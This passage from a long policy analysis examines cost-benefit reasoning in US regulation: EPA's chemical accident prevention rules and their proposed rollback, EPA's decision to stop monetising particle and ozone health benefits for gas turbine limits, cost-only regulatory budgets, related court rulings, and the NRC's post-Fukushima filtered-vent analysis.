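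For the 2022 proposal, EPA refused to calculate net benefits and did a break-even analysis instead. The Center for Progressive Reform, which had urged EPA not to calculate net benefits, called the agency's analysis "almost certainly the best regulatory analysis it has performed in over 40 years".

### The accident record behind the 2024 rule

EPA based the 2024 rule on accidents that facilities reported for 2016 to 2020. There were 488, or about 98 a year, by the count in EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule* (2023), a draft that the agency prepared for White House review. The final notice from EPA values the average annual loss at $540.2 million in 2022 dollars:

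| Loss | Millions of dollars a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to property on site | 454.6 | 84% |
| Deaths, all on site | 37.6 | 7% |
| Damage to property off site | 35.7 | 7% |
| Injuries and medical treatment | 6.1 | 1% |
| Evacuation | 3.8 | 0.7% |
| Sheltering in place | 2.5 | 0.5% |

Property damage makes up 91% of the total. EPA valued each death at $10.4 million, so the amount for deaths represents about 18 deaths over the five years. Using DOT's current value of $14.2 million would add only about $14 million a year. The result therefore hardly depends on the value of a statistical life, unlike the result for the backup camera rule.

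The amounts for evacuation and sheltering are small because EPA assigned a low value to each person affected. It valued an evacuation at $293 per person and sheltering in place at $147, equal to eight and four hours of average after-tax pay. At these values, the five-year totals represent about 65,000 people who evacuated and 86,000 who sheltered. Community and health groups count more than 764,000 people who did either between 2004 and 2025, in Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment, Air Alliance Houston* (2026). Even that many people would add up to at most about $10 million a year, so anyone who thinks these events matter more has to dispute the amount EPA assigns per person.

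The average accident cost $5.54 million because a few explosions account for most of the losses. The median cost was only $50,000, mostly for a worker's injury. The costliest accident in the EPA's 2022 analysis was the 2019 explosion and fire at a TPC Group plant in Port Neches, Texas, which forced 50,000 people to evacuate. The agency put the damage at $615.5 million in 2020 dollars, and the 2024 notice gives $700 million for the costliest accident of the period. One accident therefore makes up about a quarter of the five-year loss, and without it the annual average would be about $400 million.

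This also complicates comparisons over time. Most of the apparent increase in the priced loss, from $275 million a year in the 2017 review to $540 million in 2024, came from recounting and repricing. When EPA updated its accident data and applied its new prices to the older periods, the average annual loss rose to $473 million for 2004–2013 and from $214 million to $442 million for 2014–2016. On the new figures, accidents fell from roughly 163 a year in 2004–2013 to 138 in 2014–2016 and 98 in 2016–2020. The annual loss fell from $473 million to $442 million, then rose to $540 million because of Port Neches.

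Critics of the 2026 proposal have used the $540 million figure loosely. It is the average annual loss from all reported accidents in 2016–2020, whether or not they affected anyone outside the plant. About 92% of the loss occurred on site, and offsite losses came to $42.3 million a year. The Environmental Protection Network, an organization of former EPA staff, opposed the proposal in *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The document's summary puts about $540 million in annual damages beside 335 accidents with offsite effects in 2014–2023, and a reader could easily conclude that those accidents caused that damage.

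### Losses without a price

The $540 million covers only what facilities have to report. EPA names these losses that it could not price:

- lost output at damaged plants
- emergency response
- lawsuits and claims
- lower house prices nearby
- illness from exposure to toxic chemicals
- environmental damage
- further costs of evacuation and sheltering
- major catastrophes

Some accidents are also missing from the data. In June 2019, explosions and a fire at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery released hydrofluoric acid. The company took the process out of the program before its next report was due, so the accident was never included.

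EPA had evidence of the size of several of these losses. Marsh, an insurance and risk consultancy, has found that business interruption after large accidents in the energy industry usually costs two to three times as much as the property damage. In its draft, EPA applied that multiple to the onsite damage and estimated business interruption at $909 million to $1.36 billion a year, more than all the priced losses together.

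That range is probably too high. Marsh's data come from very large accidents, and most accidents in EPA's record did no property damage. Two refineries in the Marsh reports each suffered $240 million in damage, but one kept operating and the other shut for six months. Insurance claims also measure what the owner lost, including sales that went to other producers. The draft cites a RAND study that found a 2015 accident at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance cost California drivers more than $2.4 billion in higher gasoline prices. Part of that is a transfer to refiners who still had gasoline to sell.

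The largest estimate is for lost home value. In a 2023 study that EPA describes, Dennis Guignet and colleagues found that homes near an accident with offsite effects lost 2% to 3% of their value and took about 10 to 12 years to recover. The loss averaged $5,350 per home and totaled $39.5 billion around the 661 facilities in their data that had such accidents. That is about $60 million per facility, so on this measure alone the 2024 rule would cover its cost if it prevented these losses around five facilities a year.

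EPA rightly left the amount out of its total because it would partly double-count injuries and damage. Lower prices may also reflect an existing danger that buyers noticed only after an accident, and some buyers who avoid one neighborhood will pay more for a house in another. If only a tenth of the $60 million were a new loss to society, the rule would have to protect 43 facilities a year. The network's figure is 335 accidents with offsite effects in ten years, or about 34 a year.

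Some of the remaining costs are minor, and others are impossible to estimate. When about 300 firefighters fought a fire at a California refinery in 1999, the foam cost less than $200,000. Lawyers and insurers handled about 5,200 property claims after a refinery explosion in 1988. For evacuations, EPA lists bottled water, missed school, pets left behind and hotel rooms at an average of $154 a night. Facilities report whether a release killed fish or damaged crops, but not the dollar value of the damage, and EPA has no figures for illness that develops later.

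The 1989 explosion at Phillips's plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers and did $1.8 billion in property damage. With deaths and injuries included, the total loss is a little over $2 billion. One such explosion in the 35 years before the 2024 rule averages about $58 million a year, so preventing all of them would cover less than a quarter of the rule's cost. A disaster on the scale of Bhopal, with 3,700 deaths, would amount to $38.5 billion at EPA's value per death. The rule would break even on such disasters alone if it lowered their annual probability by about 1 in 150. No American chemical accident has come close to that scale, so the records can't show whether the risk was ever that high.

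### The share of losses the rule must prevent

The 2024 rule costs $256.9 million a year, so it must prevent 48% of the $540.2 million in priced losses to cover its cost. That is a large share of the remaining losses for a rule that adds to an existing safety program.

In its draft, EPA divided the rule's cost by the average loss per accident and concluded that the rule would have to prevent at most 47 of about 100 accidents a year to break even. It warned readers to view the result "with caution" because it had not priced many of the losses. In the cost and benefit summary of the final notice, EPA kept the annual cost and the annual loss but left out the number 47, and wrote that preventing "a single high-cost accident annually" would offset the cost.

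Neither version is much help. The 47 accidents would have to be of average cost, and few accidents are. Preventing 47 of median cost would avoid only about $2.4 million. The single-accident version is misleading because, although preventing an accident like Port Neches would more than cover a year's cost, the record contains only one that costly in five years. Preventing one every five years would be worth $140 million a year, a little over half the annual cost.

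The result also depends heavily on which losses an analyst includes:

| Losses counted | Annual loss | Share the rule must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Priced losses, as in the 2024 rule | $540 million | 48% |
| Without the costliest accident | $400 million | 64% |
| At the 2023 number of accidents (81) | $449 million | 57% |
| Priced losses plus a quarter of EPA's low estimate of lost output | $767 million | 33% |
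| Priced losses plus all of that estimate | $1,449 million | 18% |

The share in the first row is 48% at either discount rate, once an inconsistency in EPA's 2024 notice is corrected. In that notice, EPA put the annual cost at $296.9 million at a 7% rate, which would raise the share to 55%. That cost includes $204.9 million a year for installing safer technology, but the ten-year total in the same table works out to $167.0 million a year, which is also the figure EPA uses in its 2026 proposal. With the lower figure, the rule costs about $259 million a year at 7%.

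The rule EPA proposed in 2022 had to prevent a much smaller share of losses to cover its cost. It would have cost $75.8 million a year against priced losses of $477 million, so it had to prevent 16% of them, which EPA's 2022 analysis expressed as fewer than about 15 accidents a year. The final rule costs more than three times as much, mainly because EPA decided to make some plants install safeguards as well as study them. A single percentage for the whole rule doesn't show how much its requirements differ. Installing safeguards costs $168.7 million a year, so that requirement alone has to prevent 31% of the priced losses. Studying safer technology has to prevent 8%, outside audits 1.4% and root-cause investigations about 0.1%.

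The safeguards also apply to fewer accidents. Only refineries and chemical makers have to consider safer technology, and the draft attributes about 41 accidents a year to them. Their accidents are probably much costlier than a leak from a cold store, so the safeguards could still prevent 31% of all losses, but to do so they would have to prevent more than 31% of the losses at these plants.

EPA's total includes damage to onsite property, which plant owners already have a motive to prevent. Without it, the priced losses fall to about $86 million a year, a third of the rule's cost. EPA was right to include it, since a burned-out unit is a loss to society whoever owned it. But the case for the rule then depends on owners failing to take precautions that would save them money, or on large losses to neighbors that EPA couldn't price.

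The Center for Progressive Reform argues that a break-even number is compelling evidence for a rule if the number is lower than what the rule will probably prevent. EPA never estimated what the rule would probably prevent. It said in the draft that it had no data on how much each requirement would contribute, then judged the costs reasonable anyway.

### The proposal to undo the rule

In the 2026 proposal, EPA estimates a net saving of $234.7 million to $240.3 million a year at a 3% discount rate. The range depends on whether the agency abolishes outside audits at once or keeps them in a reduced form for ten years. About 70% of the saving, $168.7 million, comes from no longer requiring plants to install safer technology. New requirements would cost about $10 million a year, mostly because every new process in the program's strictest tier would need a safer-technology analysis.

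The preamble's summary of benefits gives no dollar value for accidents that may return. It mentions clarity, fewer redundant requirements and stable public access to information, and refers readers to chapter 6 of the impact analysis for "potential benefits and disbenefits". The agency also asks for comments on its assumption that cheaper alternatives bring lower benefits, which implies that it expects the proposal to forgo some benefits. Even without estimating that loss, the agency could have given the break-even amount. On the 2024 figures, the proposal fails a cost-benefit test if it allows more than 43% to 44% of the priced losses to return.

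EPA's case begins with a fall in accidents at facilities in the program, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. That is a drop of 45%, while the number of facilities fell by only 7%. The agency concludes that many plants already had successful prevention programs. This is a fair point about the baseline, and it raises the break-even share to 57%. But recent counts can rise as late reports come in, as the agency acknowledged in 2024. For example, EPA's dollar totals imply about 13 deaths for 2016–2020 in its 2022 analysis and about 18 for the same years in the 2024 rule. The number of accidents is also little help in predicting another disaster like the one at Port Neches.

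The agency also argues that the 2024 rule departs unnecessarily from the workplace standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, with which Congress told it to coordinate. It says some of the rule's requirements are duplicative. But dropping a requirement that workplace rules already impose saves almost nothing, so most of the claimed saving of $234.7 million to $240.3 million must come from requirements that are not duplicative.

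For plants with poor safety records, EPA would rely on enforcement, including court orders to install safeguards. It would either drop the requirement for outside audits or limit it to plants with two or more accidents in five years. EPA also says that some of the information the 2024 rule makes public could help someone attack a plant.

Opponents filed their replies on May 11, 2026, after EPA extended the deadline by a month. Twenty attorneys general, including those of New York and California, and the county attorney of Harris County, Texas, signed *Rulemaking Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026). They argue that the Clean Air Act requires EPA to prevent accidental releases "to the greatest extent practicable", and that reducing the burden on industry is no reason to do less. They also object to limiting the safer-technology analysis to new processes, arguing that most of the danger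 lies in aging equipment already running. On overlap, they answer that the two agencies have separate legal duties and coordinated closely when EPA wrote the 2024 rule.

The attorneys general list recent accidents in their jurisdictions, including a hydrogen sulfide release at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, in October 2024 that killed two workers and injured 35. The list shows that serious accidents continue, but not that the 2024 requirements would have prevented them, which is the point in dispute. The argument about old equipment is more useful because it concerns effectiveness. A plant built decades ago could keep running for decades without an analysis that a newer plant has to do.

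### Proof before a rule takes effect

The proposal's central objection is that no specific data show that the 2024 requirements "would reduce or have reduced" accidents. Nobody could yet have data showing that they have, because plants don't have to comply with most of the requirements until May 10, 2027. EPA notes that it is acting before the compliance dates. Its accident counts stop in 2023, the year before it issued the rule. The Environmental Protection Network correctly objects that a decline before 2024 can't show whether the 2024 requirements work.

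The other half of the objection, that nothing shows the requirements would reduce accidents, is harder to answer. In 2019 the agency found that accident rates in states and localities that already had similar requirements were no lower than national rates. It reversed its position in 2022 after New Jersey's environmental department commented on the state's own program. New Jersey had only zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries, too few to support a conclusion. Suppose the state would have had five accidents in five years without its requirements, and that they prevented a quarter of them. There would still be about a one in three chance of five or more accidents, which would make the program look useless.

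For the 2024 rule the agency relied instead on case studies, its own technical judgment and the views of researchers and the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents. EPA's 2022 analysis also reviews published studies, but most concern the cheaper requirements. In India, factories cut their pollution after a reform made outside auditors more independent. Eleven studies of root-cause analysis in health care all reported safer care, though the researchers who collected them called the evidence anecdotal. The board found that companies had missed the root causes of similar incidents before three serious accidents, including the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Evidence of this kind may be enough to support outside audits, which have to prevent only 1.4% of losses, but it is not enough for a requirement that has to prevent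 31%.

So EPA has a reasonable complaint about the most expensive part of the 2024 rule and a weak one about the rest. It says it could obtain accident-prevention benefits at lower cost by requiring safer-technology analysis only for new processes and audits only after repeated accidents, but it offers no data on how many accidents either version would prevent. If missing data count against a requirement, they should count equally against EPA's claim that a weaker one is enough.

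EPA has asked for comments on how to get better data, and one way would be to stagger the deadlines. Suppose the safeguards prevented 31% of accidents at refineries and chemical makers, and half of those plants had to install them five years before the others. EPA could then expect about 70 accidents in the early group and 100 in the late one, a difference that chance would seldom produce. The test would take longer in practice, because the 2024 rule requires safeguards at only some of these plants. It would also measure the number of accidents better than their cost. One explosion accounted for a quarter of the losses in five years, so the cost comparison could depend on which group happened to have the next explosion of that size.

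## Air pollution controls and rule budgets: when only costs get a dollar figure

EPA has for decades estimated the deaths and illnesses that its air pollution rules avoid, whereas it had no reliable estimate of how many accidents its requirements for chemical plants would prevent. In January 2026 the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, although it still estimates firms' compliance costs in dollars. Its analyses of air rules now resemble the regulatory budgets that the United States and Britain have used, which count the costs of rules but omit most of the losses they prevent.

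### The turbine rule

Gas turbines burn natural gas to generate electricity or drive pumps and compressors, and they emit nitrogen oxides (NOx). In the air, NOx helps form ozone and fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometers across), both of which researchers have linked to early deaths. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its standards for new turbines at least every eight years, but the agency had last revised them in 2006.

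In late 2024 EPA proposed tighter limits on NOx from turbines. Most of the limits assumed that a turbine would have selective catalytic reduction, which injects ammonia into the exhaust to turn NOx into nitrogen and water. The final rule, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), assumes this equipment only on large new turbines that run at more than 45% of their capacity over a year, and nearly all recent turbines of that kind already have it. For large, highly efficient turbines that run less, the rule loosens the limit from 15 parts per million to 25. *EPA's final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026), from the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, quotes an attorney at the group who called the final rule "far weaker" than the proposal.

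### From tons of pollution to dollars

EPA's last dollar estimate of the health benefits of turbine limits is in EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024), which accompanied the proposal. The calculation multiplies four things:

annual benefit = tons avoided × change in exposure per ton × deaths and illnesses per unit of exposure × value of each

To estimate the cut in NOx emissions, EPA assumed that firms would keep building the same mix of turbines they built from 2019 to 2023. It concluded that the proposal would cut emissions by 198 tons in 2027 and, as the number of new turbines grew, by 2,659 tons in 2032.

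Exposure is the pollution in the air that people breathe. To estimate it, EPA would ideally have run a computer model of weather and atmospheric chemistry, but it said it lacked the time. It instead used results from earlier modeling of industrial boilers, whose chimneys and locations it judged most like those of turbines.

EPA estimates avoided deaths from studies in which epidemiologists follow large groups of people and compare death rates at different levels of pollution. Suppose a rule slightly cleans the air over a city where 10,000 adults die each year, and the studies imply that the death rate will fall by 0.1%. The rule then prevents ten deaths a year. EPA estimates heart attacks, new cases of asthma and other illnesses in a similar way.

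The agency valued a statistical life at $12.8 million in 2022 dollars, so preventing the ten deaths in the example would be worth $128 million. For hospital admissions and some other effects, it used the cost of treatment, which leaves out pain and suffering. This omission has little effect on total benefits, because avoided deaths make up 98% of the benefits from fine particles and 95% of those from ozone.

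EPA had already combined the last three terms into a value per ton. For fine particles formed from NOx, that value is about $19,750 or $40,800 in 2023 dollars, depending on the studies the agency uses. Multiplying by 2,659 tons gives about $53 million or $108 million for 2032, and ozone adds about $15 million or $120 million. The present value of the fine-particle and ozone benefits combined is $200 million or $670 million over 2025 to 2032.

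### A range compared with a blank

The equipment also does some harm, because a little of the ammonia escapes and forms fine particles of its own. EPA priced that harm with the same method. Its figures for the proposal, in millions of 2023 dollars at a 2% discount rate, give these results:

| | Low estimate | High estimate | Only costs priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health benefits of less NOx | 200 | 670 | No figure |
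| Harm from escaped ammonia | −76 | −160 | No figure |
| Compliance cost | −166 | −166 | −166 |
| Net result | −42 | 344 | −166 |

Running the equipment also takes energy, which would add about 53,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide over the period. At $250 a ton, close to the value EPA was using, that would lower the first two net results by about $13 million.

Even when EPA put a dollar figure on every effect it could, the proposal failed a cost-benefit test on the low estimate and passed easily on the high one. The "up to $670 million" in E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* is the top of the range before subtracting any harm from ammonia.

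Even a range this wide is useful, because it shows which evidence to examine first in judging whether the proposal was worthwhile. About two-thirds of the gap between the two benefit estimates comes from ozone, mainly because the high estimate includes deaths from years of exposure and the low one includes only deaths soon after exposure. EPA's scientific review rated the link between long-term ozone exposure and respiratory harm as likely to be causal, which is below its top rating.

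A reader can also use the range to calculate how likely the high estimate must be for the proposal to have a positive expected value. If one of the two estimates is right, the high one needs more than about a one in nine chance of being correct. The column with only costs doesn't allow this calculation, since it would show −$166 million whether the pollution killed nobody or thousands of people.

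### The argument about false precision

EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) gives the agency's reasons for stopping. EPA argued that its past figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". Each step of the calculation adds uncertainty, and the agency said this uncertainty has grown as the air has become cleaner. Using a national value per ton adds more, because it treats a ton emitted beside a city the same as a ton emitted in a desert.

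The agency also questioned whether it should count health benefits in places that already meet the national air quality standards. It plans to investigate this and seek peer review of any new method. Until it is confident in the modeling, it will report changes in emissions in tons but not their dollar value. EPA has said that it can consider an effect without monetising it, and its analysis describes the illnesses that these pollutants can cause.

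Some of this criticism is sound, and EPA had itself made much of it in 2024. Nobody knew where firms would build the new turbines, and boilers were a rough substitute for them. When researchers compared EPA's values per ton with full modeling, the estimates of total benefits from fine particles were within 30% in four test cases and within 60% in a fifth. Such shortcuts did worse for NOx than for some other pollutants. An error of that size matters here because the proposal would break even if the low estimates of benefit and harm were both about a third higher.

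Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replied that EPA has long reported this uncertainty. The agency's software produces a probability distribution as well as a central estimate, and its analyses have shown how much of the benefit occurs at low concentrations. The National Academies and EPA's science advisers have repeatedly reviewed the approach and supported it. EPA's complaint that it used to publish single figures instead of ranges does not describe the turbine proposal well, because the analysis for that proposal gave two estimates throughout and repeated them with values from two other industries.

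Resources for the Future pointed out that a national air quality standard is a policy decision and doesn't mark the level at which harm stops. When EPA lowered the standard for fine particles to 9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024, it acknowledged that the size of the effect below 8 was uncertain, but said that studies continued to find no threshold. This uncertainty is a reason to report benefits at low concentrations separately, as the agency used to do, and to treat them with more caution.

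The institute's most convincing objection is that costs are uncertain too. In its 2026 analysis, EPA had no cost data on better combustion controls for smaller turbines, so it used the cost of catalytic equipment and said this probably overstated the total. It predicted how many firms would use the looser limit by starting from one comparable turbine and six others that run about as much or more. It valued 30 years of fuel savings using a gas price projected for 2030. These are reasonable ways to fill gaps, but no more reliable than using boilers to represent turbines. EPA put the resulting costs and savings in dollars, with caveats, and could have done the same for health effects.

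### A looser limit recorded as a saving

EPA's final analysis shows how much the choice can matter. At a 3% discount rate, the agency estimates that the tighter limits cost $19.4 million in present value and that the looser limit saves $53.2 million to $106.4 million. The rule as a whole therefore appears to save $33.8 million to $87.0 million.

From 2027 to 2032, the tighter limits cut NOx by about 1,750 tons in total, while the looser one adds about 990 to 1,970 tons. On EPA's figures, the rule's net effect over those six years could therefore range from a cut of about 765 tons, if few firms use the looser limit, to an increase of about 220 tons, if many do. The agency calls the extra pollution a "disbenefit" but does not assign it a dollar value.

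EPA also counted fuel savings over each turbine's 30-year life but reported the extra NOx only through 2032. On EPA's assumptions, one efficient turbine saves about $26 million in fuel over its life, net of its higher purchase price. It also emits about 117 more tons of NOx a year than the turbine a firm would otherwise build. The 2024 analysis implies a value of about $25,000 or $87,000 a ton for ozone and fine particles together. At those values, the extra pollution would do about $58 million or $200 million in harm over 30 years, at least twice the saving.

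A full comparison might still favor the looser limit. An efficient turbine burns less gas, which would avoid roughly 29,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. At $250 a ton, that would be worth about $140 million over 30 years, and EPA didn't price it either. If the carbon savings are included, the looser limit is worthwhile on the low estimate of health harm but not on the high one.

### What the law requires for air standards

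These dollar figures did not determine the turbine limits. Section 111 of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to base each limit on what the best system of reducing emissions can achieve, considering cost and choosing only among systems that firms have adequately demonstrated. As Mondaq explains, a federal appeals court held in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) that considering cost under this section doesn't require a quantified cost-benefit analysis. The judge doubted that anyone could quantify the benefit of cleaner air. EPA likewise said in its 2024 proposal that it was not comparing monetised benefits with costs when it evaluated the cost of controls.

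Headlines that claimed EPA now values a human life at zero therefore went too far. But although the turbine rule falls below the $100 million threshold for a full analysis, EPA's statement that it no longer puts a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone is not limited to rules that small. According to Resources for the Future, avoided deaths from these two pollutants have accounted for most of the benefits of all federal regulations in recent decades.

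The estimates also help an agency choose among options and defend its choice in public. When EPA tightened the fine particle standard in 2024, it opened its announcement by saying the rule would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and produce up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. If EPA weakened a standard with effects that large now, its analysis would show the savings in dollars but the added pollution in tons.

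### Budgets that count only costs

A regulatory budget limits the total cost that new rules may add. In January 2017, President Trump's Executive Order 13771 required agencies to identify two existing rules to repeal for each new one and to use the savings to offset the new rule's cost. President Biden revoked it in 2021. Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed in January 2025, raised the number of repeals to ten and required the total cost of that year's new rules, minus the savings from repeals, to be well below zero.

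Suppose an agency adopts a rule that costs $60 million a year and avoids $100 million in losses. To make room, it repeals ten old rules that cost $8 million each, or $80 million in total. The budget records:

$60 million − $80 million = −$20 million

That counts as a success. But if the ten old rules had been avoiding $150 million in losses a year, repealing them would leave society $70 million a year worse off. The new rule is worth $40 million a year, so the agency's decisions together would lose $30 million a year. If the old rules had been avoiding only $20 million a year, the same decisions would gain $100 million a year. The budget shows −$20 million in both cases.

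Supporters have a reasonable case for some kind of budget. Agencies have little reason to revisit old rules, and hundreds of rules that each pass a cost-benefit test can still add up to a heavy burden on a small firm. A ministry with a fixed budget has to choose between worthwhile projects, and supporters want regulators to face a similar limit when their rules make others spend money. The orders also left in place the separate duty to weigh benefits under Executive Order 12866.

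That last defense depends on the separate analysis having usable figures. If the analysis puts a dollar figure on forgone benefits, an official can see when a repeal that helps the budget does more harm than good. If it doesn't, both documents put a dollar figure on the savings but not on the forgone benefits.

Britain used a similar system from 2011. Ministers had to remove £1 of cost to business for each £1 that a new rule added, rising to £2 from 2013 and £3 from 2016. They measured these costs with the "equivalent annual net direct cost to business", which takes a rule's direct costs to firms, subtracts its direct benefits to them, and spreads the result evenly over the years. For example, a rule might cost firms £30 million at the start and £5 million a year for ten years, and save them £2 million a year in damage to their own premises. At Britain's 3.5% discount rate, the £30 million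 is equivalent to about £3.5 million a year, so the measure is 3.5 + 5 − 2 = £6.5 million a year.

If the same rule also prevented £20 million a year in injuries to the public, the measure would still be £6.5 million. British impact assessments reported the wider effect on society separately, but the target ministers had to meet covered only the effect on business. Parliament abolished the statutory target in 2023. The following year, the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, concluded that the government's drive to cut regulation had so dominated the housing department's thinking that officials ignored or delayed even matters that affected people's lives. The finding shows how a target for costs can push safety aside, though it doesn't show that the budgets did more harm than good overall.

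### A trillion-dollar saving

In February 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, along with the 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health. The agency said the repeal would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion, mostly through cheaper vehicles. Under a budget that counts only costs, the repeal would count as an enormous success.

When EPA issued the latest standards for cars and for light and medium trucks in March 2024, it estimated net benefits of nearly $100 billion a year. The benefits included $13 billion a year in better health from cleaner air and $62 billion a year in lower spending on fuel, maintenance and repairs. Neither amount is deducted from the headline saving of $1.3 trillion. The 2024 estimate and the headline saving cover different vehicles and periods, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. But even someone who gives no weight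 to climate change would have to weigh the savings against about $75 billion a year in other forgone benefits, or explain why the earlier figures were wrong.

In *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, the law professor Dan Farber (2026) calls EPA's claimed savings from repealing major environmental rules "a house of cards". Researchers at Resources for the Future found a similar problem in 2018 when they examined rules the first Trump administration was considering repealing. Industry's savings alone favored repealing a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas operations, but counting the forgone benefits reversed the result.

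### Side benefits

Many air rules aimed at one pollutant also reduce another. Analysts call these gains side benefits or co-benefits, and the dispute over them affects some of the largest figures in American regulation. EPA's 2012 limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants would have cost about $9.6 billion a year. The agency could put a dollar value on only $4 million to $6 million a year in benefits from cutting the toxic pollutants themselves. The equipment that removes those pollutants also removes fine particles and the gases that form them, and including these reductions brought the benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

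Critics object that an agency can use side benefits to justify almost any rule, even when it has little evidence on the pollutant that Congress told it to control. EPA can already regulate fine particles directly, perhaps at lower cost. It might also count the same reduction twice, once for a rule on particles and again for a rule on mercury.

These objections are good reasons to examine a rule's alternatives and its baseline. If another rule would cut the particles anyway, the baseline should already include that cut. If a direct rule would achieve the same cut more cheaply, the agency should compare the two rules. Neither objection justifies leaving out deaths that a rule would prevent. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells agencies to consider important side benefits along with unintended risks. In 2024, EPA did both, counting side benefits and subtracting the harm caused by ammonia.

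The objection is weaker still for turbines. Under the mercury rule, the equipment also caught particles, which were a separate pollutant. The turbine rule limits NOx, which forms fine particles and ozone. These account for all of the health benefits that EPA priced in 2024, so treating them as a side effect would leave the rule with almost no measured benefits.

### What courts have said about leaving out one side

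The mercury limits reached the Supreme Court in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). The Clean Air Act let EPA regulate power plants' toxic emissions if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary", and the agency had made that finding without considering cost. The court ruled against EPA and wrote that "No regulation is 'appropriate' if it does significantly more harm than good". It didn't require the agency to put a dollar value on every advantage and disadvantage, and it didn't decide whether side benefits count.

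In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026) argue that courts increasingly expect agencies to weigh both costs and benefits unless a statute forbids it. Both worked at OIRA under President George W. Bush, Graham as its head. They cite a 2023 appeals court decision against a fishing rule whose "insignificant benefits" didn't justify its costs in money and privacy. In 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down a merger notification rule, partly because the Federal Trade Commission hadn't adequately shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs. Most of the cases they list involve agencies that neglected costs or overstated benefits. The same reasoning should apply to an agency that neglects benefits, since it can't know whether a repeal does more harm than good without considering what the rule prevented.

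In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), an appeals court found it arbitrary for NHTSA to give no value to reduced carbon dioxide emissions when it used a cost-benefit comparison to set fuel economy standards for light trucks. NHTSA had left the value out because it said published estimates varied too widely. The court accepted that the estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

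EPA's argument about fine particles and ozone is close to the one NHTSA lost with in 2008. But the turbine rule is easier to defend in court, because NHTSA had chosen its standards by comparing costs with benefits and EPA says it did not. The 2008 decision is a greater threat to a rule that an agency justifies by its net savings, or to one issued under a statute that requires the agency to weigh advantages against disadvantages.

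The Environmental Defense Fund, the Clean Air Task Force, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club have petitioned EPA to reconsider and strengthen the turbine rule. The Environmental Defense Fund has published the petition. EPA (2026) issued corrections to the rule in mid-2026, but they dealt with technical and typographical errors in the regulatory text.

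## Nuclear reactors: filtered vents after Fukushima

Air pollution kills people every year, so EPA can base its estimates on records of real deaths. Severe reactor accidents are so rare that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has to estimate their frequency mainly from models. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its six reactors melted down. In November 2012 *Consideration of Additional Requirements for Containment Venting Systems for Boiling Water Reactors* (SECY-12-0157), a paper by the NRC's staff, recommended that 31 American reactors put filters on their emergency vents. The staff recommended this even though, in their main estimate, the benefits they could price came to no more than a tenth of the cost. The commissioners who head the agency rejected the proposal.

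### What the vent does

A containment is the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in if a reactor's fuel melts. The 31 reactors are boiling-water reactors, 23 with a Mark I containment and 8 with a Mark II. Both types use a large pool of water to condense escaping steam. If cooling fails for long enough, steam builds up and reacts with the overheated metal around the fuel to produce hydrogen. The pressure can then burst the containment. A vent is a pipe with valves that lets gas out before this happens. Lowering the pressure also makes it easier to pump in cooling water.

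Once the fuel has melted, the vented gas carries radioactive particles. A filter, such as a tank of water that the gas bubbles through, traps most of them. Engineers rate filters by their "decontamination factor". A factor of 10 means that a tenth of the particles get through. *MACCS2 Consequence Analysis for BWR Mark I and Mark II Filtered Containment Venting* (Osborn, Bixler and colleagues, 2012), written for the NRC, models how this factor affects cancer risk, contaminated land and the public's radiation dose.

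According to the NRC staff's risk evaluation, a filtered vent keeps the release small only if the vent works and nothing else opens the containment, such as molten fuel burning through its steel liner. The staff put the chance of successful venting without a rupture or melt-through at 66.9%. At Fukushima the operators struggled to open the vents at all. An industry consultant quoted in Power Magazine called that the major problem and said that the delay led to the hydrogen explosions. A filter might reduce such delays, because officials may order venting sooner if they know that the filter will trap most of the radioactive material.

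In March 2012 the NRC had already ordered these plants to have reliable vents for use before the fuel is damaged. In its paper, the staff considered whether the vents should also work after a meltdown and whether to add filters.

### The calculation

The NRC staff's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements for Containment Venting Systems* assumes a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or once in 50,000 years of operation. With 31 reactors and about 26 years left for each, the chance of at least one such accident is 1.6%.

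To estimate the harm, the staff modeled an accident at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. They measured the public's exposure in person-rem, the sum of individual doses. They valued each person-rem at $2,000 by multiplying a $3 million value of a statistical life by a 0.0007 risk of serious health damage per rem, then rounding.

An appendix to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) lists the losses in the model accident. The table uses the staff's annual figures to split the avoided offsite loss into its two parts.

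| Loss in one accident | Without a filter | Avoided by a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose (530,000 person-rem) | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Land and property off site | $1.9 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Damage and lost power on site | $3.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Total | About $6 billion | $3.7 billion |

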